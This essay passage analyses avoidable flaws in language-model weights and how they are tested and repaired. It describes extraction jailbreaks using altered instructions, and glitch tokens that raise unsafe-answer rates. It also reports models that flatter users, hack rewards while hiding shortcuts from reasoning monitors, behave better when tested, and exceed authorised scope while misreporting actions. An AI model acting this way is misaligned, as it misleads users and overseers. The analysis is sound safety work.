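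The usual training method changes the step that updates the weights. It calculates the slopes separately for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit, adds them up and then adds random noise. Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise is typically around 10. The noise then hides a single example's effect on the weights but not the combined effect of a thousand examples that push in the same direction, so the model in effect learns what many examples have in common.

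The same arithmetic weakens the protection for repeated text. If a record appears k times, the exponent grows from ε to kε. With ε = 2 and ten copies, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. A developer who wants a meaningful guarantee therefore has to remove duplicates first.

Google has shown that differential privacy can work for the entire training of a small language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Other developers had often applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which the VaultGemma team warns can create "a false sense of security" because the text from pre-training remains exposed.

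VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with 50 tokens at a time from its training data. But Google judged VaultGemma only roughly as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The team expects better methods to narrow the gap.

Feldman cites image classifiers whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, when researchers trained them privately. As his theory predicts, private models mostly fail on unusual examples, and their accuracy drops most for groups that the data represents poorly. A developer could therefore protect the people in a dataset but end up with a model that works less well for minority users.

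Training a general-purpose model with differential privacy would mean giving up years of progress, a far greater loss than most leaks, so a developer who trained one without it in 2025 wasn't careless for that reason alone. The judgment could easily be different for a small model trained on hospital records, because each leak does more harm and the model has only one task.

### How much of a book can come out

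Books are the best-studied case because anyone can compare a model's output with the original. Cooper and colleagues tested models with downloadable weights in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The figure was 4.4% for a model of similar size, with 65 billion weights, from Meta's first Llama generation.

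A tenfold difference between two models of about the same size suggests that size alone doesn't explain how much of the book a model can recite. It doesn't show that Meta could have avoided the increase without making the later model less capable, because that model was trained on more than ten times as much text and was much more capable. To separate these effects, somebody would have to retrain the later model with fewer copies of the book.

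Ahmed and colleagues report that Cooper's group could also get Llama 3.1 70B to generate whole books from a short opening. Companies that host their models add safeguards against this, so Ahmed and colleagues tested four hosted models between August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the model refused, they sent many versions of the instruction with random misspellings and shuffled words until one worked. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it to continue.

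The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered includes only long passages that match the book almost exactly.

| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures don't reliably rank the models by how much each memorised. GPT-4.1 recited most of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its low figure reflects its safeguards and may reveal little about its weights. The researchers also used different settings for each model and didn't try to find the maximum.

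Harry Potter is also close to the worst case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which they recovered nearly all of four books, two in copyright and two in the public domain.

They handled the finding the way security researchers handle a software flaw, telling the four companies in September 2025 and waiting 90 days before publishing. Three of the companies acknowledged the report. When the period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

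For hosted models like these, a filter that compares each answer with a list of known books could stop most recitation, whatever the weights contain, but people who download Llama can run it without such a filter.

### Two courts on whether weights contain a work

Courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works it was trained on. Their answers look contradictory, but the facts of the two cases differed.

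The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had asked ChatGPT questions such as what a song's chorus was, and got back the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. The court held that the models nevertheless contained the lyrics, because simple prompts could produce them, and that storing them there was a reproduction under copyright law.

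The court considered it irrelevant whether one speaks of storing data or of parameters that reflect what the model learned, according to the translation on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law. The judges noted that researchers assume repeated training items are the cause of memorization. According to an account of the judgment on Mondaq, the probabilities of the tokens in memorized lyrics were "often close to 100%", which is roughly what the arithmetic of the 50-token test would require.

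OpenAI also relied on an exception in European law that allows copying for text and data mining. The court agreed that the exception covers assembling the training data, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose what it had earned from them. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the models' architecture, and because the prompts were so simple.

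The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model outside the United Kingdom, so Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, finding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

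Getty had never said that it did. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge therefore had no example of the model reproducing a picture, unlike the judges in Munich, who had nine lyrics that a model had reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American cases over training on books also pointed out that the claimants had no compelling evidence of a model reproducing their work.

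There is no general answer to whether weights contain the works they were trained on, because the same model can store one song almost perfectly and retain nothing recognisable of a million others. An extraction test can often distinguish the two cases.

Both rulings are under appeal. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the German case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. A central question in Getty's appeal is whether an infringing copy has to store the work. If it doesn't, English law could treat a model as an infringing copy even if it had memorised nothing.

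On 31 July 2026 the Munich court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour, this time against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, reports that this judgment isn't final either.

The EU's highest court may settle some of this. In November 2026, its adviser Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion in a case that McDermott's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (2026) calls the court's first on generative AI. He suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. His suggestion concerns a model's output, so people could still disagree about what the model itself contains.

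According to the accounts above, the Munich court's finding of infringement didn't depend on whether OpenAI could have kept the lyrics out of its models at reasonable cost. In that respect, copyright already works somewhat like the strict liability that Weil wants for other harms. Whether the memorization was avoidable depends on what the model memorized.

### Copied texts, private records and rare facts

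A text with many copies in the data is the easiest case. The model doesn't need the exact words of a bestseller to discuss its plot, which it can learn from reviews and summaries. Developers have known since 2021 how to remove most of the repetition with little or no downside. Much of this memorization was therefore avoidable, though quotations scattered across the web will still cause some. Memorization is a vulnerability only if reciting the text wrongs somebody. Users may well want a model that can recite the psalms, and a developer could reasonably leave those copies in.

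A private record, such as an identity number on a forgotten web page, may appear only once in the training data. Feldman's argument that a learner can't tell a useless single example from a useful one doesn't excuse the developer for including it, because his theorem takes the training data as given and the developer chooses that data. A developer knows that an identity number won't help the model with anything else, and a simple program can recognise most such numbers by their format.

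Suppose the data contains 100,000 identity numbers and training would make 1 in 1,000 of them extractable, creating 100 potential leaks. A filter that removes 95% of the numbers before training leaves about 5. If each leak does $10,000 of harm, the filter prevents up to $950,000 of harm. That is probably far more than the filter costs, so the 95 leaks it prevents were avoidable. Differential privacy could further reduce the risk of the other five, but for a general-purpose model the loss of ability would usually outweigh the harm prevented, so they are residual risk.

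The filter works less well on private matters in ordinary prose. No fixed pattern identifies a blog post about a neighbour's divorce, and a program strict enough to catch it would also remove many novels and news reports. Some personal details are also copied many times, such as an address listed on dozens of directory sites. These need the same remedy as bestsellers, because ten copies are enough to make even VaultGemma's guarantee nearly worthless.

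Training is meant to make a model memorize rare but useful facts. If only one medical paper reports that two drugs are dangerous together, a model that has forgotten it may give a harmful answer to a doctor who asks about them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of what it has seen. Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between the drug warning and the identity number. If each appears in only one sequence, the guarantee limits what the model can learn from either.

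Ideally the model would learn the warning without memorizing the paper's exact wording, but Brown and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a learner can always do this from one example. A developer who wants the model to know the fact may have to accept some risk that it will also reproduce the sentence that states it.

A single document can contain both rare information that a model may need to memorise and rare information that it doesn't need. For example, a published report on an unusual disease may describe symptoms that no other text records and also name the patient. The model may have to memorise the symptoms to help the next patient, but it doesn't need the name, which the developer could have deleted before training.

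## Flaws traced to an identifiable mistake in training

A developer who leaves a patient's name in the training data has made an identifiable mistake. A few other flaws have causes that are nearly as clear. Flaws like these are the closest thing in model weights to programming errors.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

A language model reads text as tokens, and its developer fixes the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. The sample is smaller than the model's training data and may come from a different source. A string common in the sample gets its own token even if it almost never appears in the training data.

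Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some of these tokens to their source. StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, has several long tokens that come from one document full of run-together filler text. Merging also leaves intermediate pieces in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because merging produced it as a step toward the username "TheNitromeFan", and the shorter piece rarely occurs alone.

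The weights include a row of numbers for each token the model can read. The text in a training step changes a row only if it contains that row's token, just as clean examples never changed the trigger weight w in the backdoor example. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.001%, a row that nothing else changes will shrink to less than 1% of its original size after 500,000 steps. When the token appears in a prompt, the model has almost no information about it and may invent a meaning or produce garbled text. People call these glitch tokens, and the best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

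This shrinkage lets Land and Bartolo find suspect tokens from the weights alone. They measure the length of each row (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and suspect the tokens with the shortest rows. The search is more complicated in models that use the same rows for reading and writing, because every training step adjusts all the rows to make absent tokens less likely. Those adjustments push the rows of unused tokens in roughly the same direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens they know to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way.

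To confirm their suspicions, they then prompt the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. They checked the 2% shortlist on OLMo, a model with public training data. Of the 191 OLMo tokens that failed the repetition test, 175 were on it.

| Model | Origin of the vocabulary | Vocabulary size | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
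|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Own | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 70B | Own | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |
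| Gemma 2B | Own | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | Own | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Command R 35B | Own | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 |
| Command R+ 104B | Own | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have almost the same vocabulary, yet OLMo has about 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX's developers built the vocabulary from their own training text, while OLMo's developers reused it and trained on different text. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary, also has more of them than GPT-2. Reuse can't be the whole explanation, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary and their counts differ by a factor of four. Still, Land and Bartolo say that the main factor, apart from vocabulary size, is how well the text used to build the vocabulary matches the training text.

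Later models have glitch tokens too. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. They also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their percentages don't show that the problem has grown, because they used a much broader test. A token failed if the model couldn't repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and models can miscount the letters of familiar words.

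One example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. The model described the library correctly when the name was written as "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when it was written as one word.

### What the token checks cost

Researchers had published accounts of "SolidGoldMagikarp" and similar tokens by 2023, so anyone training a large model today has much less excuse for them than the developers of GPT-2 had in 2019. Since May 2024, developers have also had Land and Bartolo's free tool, which largely meets Christey's criterion of documentation.

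The easiest check doesn't need a trained model. A program turns each token into text and back again, and reports any that come back as something else. In Command R and R+, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this check. Cohere, which made those models, also employs Land and Bartolo, so even a developer with experts on the subject can ship the mistake. To find under-trained tokens, a developer can do a small training run first and inspect the resulting model's rows. Both checks are best done before the main run, because replacing a bad vocabulary afterwards takes a good deal of retraining.

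In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) proposes another check that uses only the weights and takes minutes on a single graphics chip. It found a glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. That token was already notorious among Chinese and Japanese users, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find unknown ones. Still, OpenAI released a model with a flaw that a check lasting minutes can expose.

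Glitch tokens can be repaired after training, but the obvious fix can break normal tokens. It deletes the merging rules that produce the glitch tokens, so that the model reads shorter pieces instead. When Tang and colleagues did this to Qwen3.8-27B, they repaired about 12,000 tokens and broke about 14,000. For example, the vocabulary builds "Infrastructure" out of the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting "rastructure" also removed "Infrastructure". Their own method keeps the rules and replaces each glitch token with a sequence of good tokens that spells the same text. It repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. Preparing the replacements took 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight chips, or at most about 17 chip-hours, which is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

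Most under-trained tokens are a reliability problem, such as when a customer gets a silly answer because a product name triggers one. But some are also a security problem. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. The rate was 6.1% when the same text was encoded with other tokens, so the glitch tokens must account for most of the unsafe answers. An outsider could also plant such a string in a web page or document that an agent reads.

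The swap doesn't change the weights, and NVIDIA could fairly cite that in support of its view. Anyone who downloads the model can apply the swap without the developer's help. But it was needed because the developer trained the model with a vocabulary that didn't fit the data, a mismatch the developer could have found with little effort.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can exploit its raters' quirks to make its answers look better without improving them.

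OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is far more detailed, and the programmer Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage postmortem.

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

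Some invented numbers show how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The total reward is:

reward = main score + a × approval score

The frank answer scores higher as long as a is below two thirds. If a starts at 0.4 and two changes each raise it by 0.15, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, by 1.075 to 1.04. Both together raise a to 0.7, which puts the flattering answer ahead, by 1.16 to 1.15, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

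Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined update on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

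That last test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too, so a good result couldn't rule out this fault.

OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions outweighed good test results and happy users. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

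The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

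### Could OpenAI have caught it?

OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk but had no test for it in its launch process. Its published rules for model behaviour already prohibited sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

Such a test is feasible, since Anthropic used an automatic classifier in 2026 to judge whether its Claude models pushed back, held their position under challenge and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

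Suppose OpenAI had run the old and new versions on 10,000 saved conversations each and had another model rate each one for sycophancy, at one cent per rating. The ratings would have cost $200. If the old version was sycophantic in 9% of conversations and the new one in 12%, the gap would have been about seven times the standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Most of the work would be writing a good definition of sycophancy and checking the ratings against people's judgement. That might take a small team a few weeks, which is very little for a product with half a billion users.

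OpenAI could have delayed the launch while it asked the uneasy testers for examples and turned them into a test. In its defence, somebody probably feels uneasy about most updates, and a company that held back every one would seldom release anything. But a delay would not have meant cancelling the update, and users would meanwhile have kept the previous version, which OpenAI went back to anyway. Those weights were already trained and in use, and few cases offer such a clear alternative.

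The update was therefore an avoidable defect but not a vulnerability, because the flattery didn't require an attack or let anyone get around a security policy. OpenAI's process reflected a similar distinction. Tests for malicious use could block a launch, while reviews of personality were much looser. After the rollback, the company said behavioural problems could also block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

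### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Models trained by reinforcement learning often find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. For instance, a model learning to write programs may write one that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is misbehaving.

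Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty is 0.5:

| What the model does | Reward if the penalty is for the shortcut | Reward if the penalty is for mentioning it |
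|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With the penalty in the right place, honesty pays best. In the wrong place, it makes silence pay best.

The results fit this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

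If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google has better evidence for its explanation than OpenAI has published for GPT-4o. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

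Google knew the danger, since it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why. Of the three mistakes, this one is the most like a bug in a program. It concerns which text the training software passes to a penalty, and ordinary testing can catch that. A programmer could feed the scoring software two records with the same answer, only one of which mentions a shortcut in the reasoning, and check that both get the same score. Writing the test might take an hour. (A lawyer might call this a manufacturing defect, because the training departed from the developer's own design.)

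No user was at risk, because this was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a released model, the same mistake could create a security flaw. Some companies monitor agents by reading their reasoning, and a model that had learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning would get past that monitoring more often. The harm would depend on how much the company relied on the monitoring.

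A correctly placed penalty can have a similar effect, though. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models were trained with a KL penalty, a common device that discourages a model from drifting far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. They learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt. A plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning stays close to what the original model would have written, and the cheating changes only a few lines. The programmer's one-hour test would find nothing wrong here. To catch the cheating, a developer has to look for shortcuts in the solutions and compare them with the reasoning, which takes more work and produces some false alarms.

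### The mistakes that get published

These cases are weak evidence that flaws in weights generally have a cause someone can name and fix, because companies mostly publish the mistakes they have understood. Suppose a developer knows of 100 flaws and has traced ten of them to a particular mistake. If it publishes eight of those ten and two of the other 90, outsiders will see an identifiable mistake behind 80% of the published flaws, even though the developer has found one behind only 10% of the flaws it knows about.

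A company has good reasons to publish the mistakes it can explain. An explained mistake makes a useful article and suggests that the problem is over, whereas an unexplained one mainly worries customers. Some mistakes also go unreported because the developer never looks for them. Google found the effects of its penalty by going back to analyse an existing run.

The explanations can also be less certain than they sound. OpenAI called its account of GPT-4o an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It hasn't published results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would settle whether that signal caused the flaw.

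Under-trained tokens are a partial exception, because outsiders can search for them in any downloadable model, even if its developer won't discuss them. These searches give a fair count of one kind of flaw, but they don't show what proportion of jailbreaks or false statements comes from an identifiable mistake.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure how much each pressure in training contributes to making a trait more common. With a method like this, OpenAI might have been able to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes. To estimate how often flaws have an identifiable cause, however, developers would need to apply such methods to a random sample of their known flaws and publish all the results, including the cases where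 they found no cause.

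## Finding flaws before release and repairing them afterwards

A developer can find a flaw by sending the model requests and counting the bad replies, without knowing what caused the flaw. But finding no bad replies is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose every request has the same chance p of producing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that n requests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

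1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of runs of n independent tests would find at least one failure. A run with no failures therefore puts the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate ruled out | Failures still possible in 100 million uses |
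|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | Above 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A flaw that appears once in a million uses has a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it would cause about 100 failures over 100 million uses.

Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that nobody suffered in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes two features of the rule that also apply to models. It works for subgroups, so if only 200 of a developer's 10,000 clean tests were in Welsh, the limit for Welsh speakers is 1.5%, not 0.03%. It can also make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is the highest rate consistent with the test results and the true rate may be far lower.

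At two cents each to run and grade, three million tests would cost $60,000, which is affordable. Collecting three million realistic requests and grading the replies accurately is harder. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, people will have to read 3,000 false alarms to find perhaps three real failures. If it also misses half the real failures, the developer needs six million tests to get the same assurance.

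Ordinary software has this problem too. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing would take far too long to establish the reliability that life-critical programs need. To show that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours, for instance, a tester would need to run it for 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. But programmers can also learn a good deal about a program by reading its code, whereas a model's developer depends much more on counting failures in tests.

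### Why the limit says little about attackers

The 3/n limit holds only if the test requests resemble the requests that people will later send, so it doesn't hold against an attacker, who looks for requests that fail.

Suppose a prompt consists of 20 choices of wording with ten options each, and exactly one of the 10²⁰ combinations makes the model fail. Random testing would practically never find it. But an attacker who can tell from the model's replies when one of the choices is right can settle them one at a time, in at most 200 attempts. The failure rate is close to zero for random prompts, but 100% for this attacker once they have found the combination.

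Real models give less helpful feedback, but the adaptive attacks on published defences worked in roughly this way. A backdoor is even harder to find by random testing, since the tester has no reason to type the trigger. A developer can use 3/n to estimate how often ordinary users will meet a flaw, but learning anything about security requires people or programs that search for attacks.

A model can also behave differently in tests than in use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests that it recognises, the limit applies to its behaviour in tests, not with customers.

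### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A request that drew a safe reply once may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures that a test hasn't produced yet. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p of a harmful reply. The tester can sample many replies, or read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful text.
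2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow the same pattern whatever the rest of the data looks like. Here, that pattern implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log p for the worst request by the same factor. The factor is two in the invented example below, so the number of zeros halves at each step.

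| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one draws a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, at least one of 100,000 users will probably send a request that produces a failure one time in ten.

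Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 requests, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

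Although 72% of forecasts landed within a factor of ten, the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more here because a developer may rely on one when deciding to release a model.

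In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the combined risk from many requests that are each unlikely to draw a harmful reply. Their forecasts from samples of 1,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

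The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The researchers also checked it only on sets of requests up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, whereas popular models handle billions of requests a day.

Sampling replies to measure very small probabilities is expensive, and newer methods reduce that cost. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a technique that steers the model towards harmful replies and then corrects for the steering:

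p = average over steered replies of [ 1 if harmful, otherwise 0 ] × (probability of the reply without steering ÷ probability with steering)

If half of the steered replies are harmful, and the ordinary model is 100,000 times less likely than the steered one to produce each harmful reply, the ordinary model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 1 in 200,000. A tester can get a rough figure from a few hundred replies instead of several hundred thousand. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator, whose results could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

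Forecasting weakens the excuse that nothing had pointed to a rare failure. Before 2025, a developer whose 1,000 tests were clean could offer that excuse. Developers can now look for warning signs in the same 1,000 requests, at least for failures that somebody thought to define and measure.

### One good answer and many

Most tests count how often a model gets a question right at the first attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this measure can miss. The Google team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions.

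The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once in repeated attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and all the versions in a family, the average fell to 86%, and the best model scored 92%. The gap between solving a family once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points across the 18 models.

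Some of the fall would be expected even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The best models' 14% failure rate therefore can't be generalized to all simple tasks, but the results do show that these models had the ability they needed and didn't always use it.

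For a buyer, this matters most when software acts on the answers without a person checking them. It also affects how to compare models, because a small difference in failure rate on a single question becomes a large one over many steps. A model that fails 3% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error 22% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that fails 2% of the time.

### A release that tests stopped

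On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

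Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier than proving that a failure is rare. A few thousand requests to each version can show that a common fault has got worse, but they can't rule out a one-in-a-million failure. OpenAI could have run this kind of comparison to test GPT-4o for sycophancy.

When OpenAI launched the flattering update to GPT-4o, it had no test for flattery and went ahead despite the unease of a few testers. This time it measured the behaviour and held the model back. The older model remained available, so customers lost only what the new one would have added. Outsiders were testing another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of October. Holding back a model can therefore be a practical alternative to releasing it, and a developer that releases a model despite similar results will find it hard to call the resulting failures unavoidable.

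### Repairing code and repairing weights

A programmer can repair the bank's website with a parameterised query without changing the rest of the program. A model's developer can choose from several kinds of repair, but none is as neat.

| Repair | What the developer does | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
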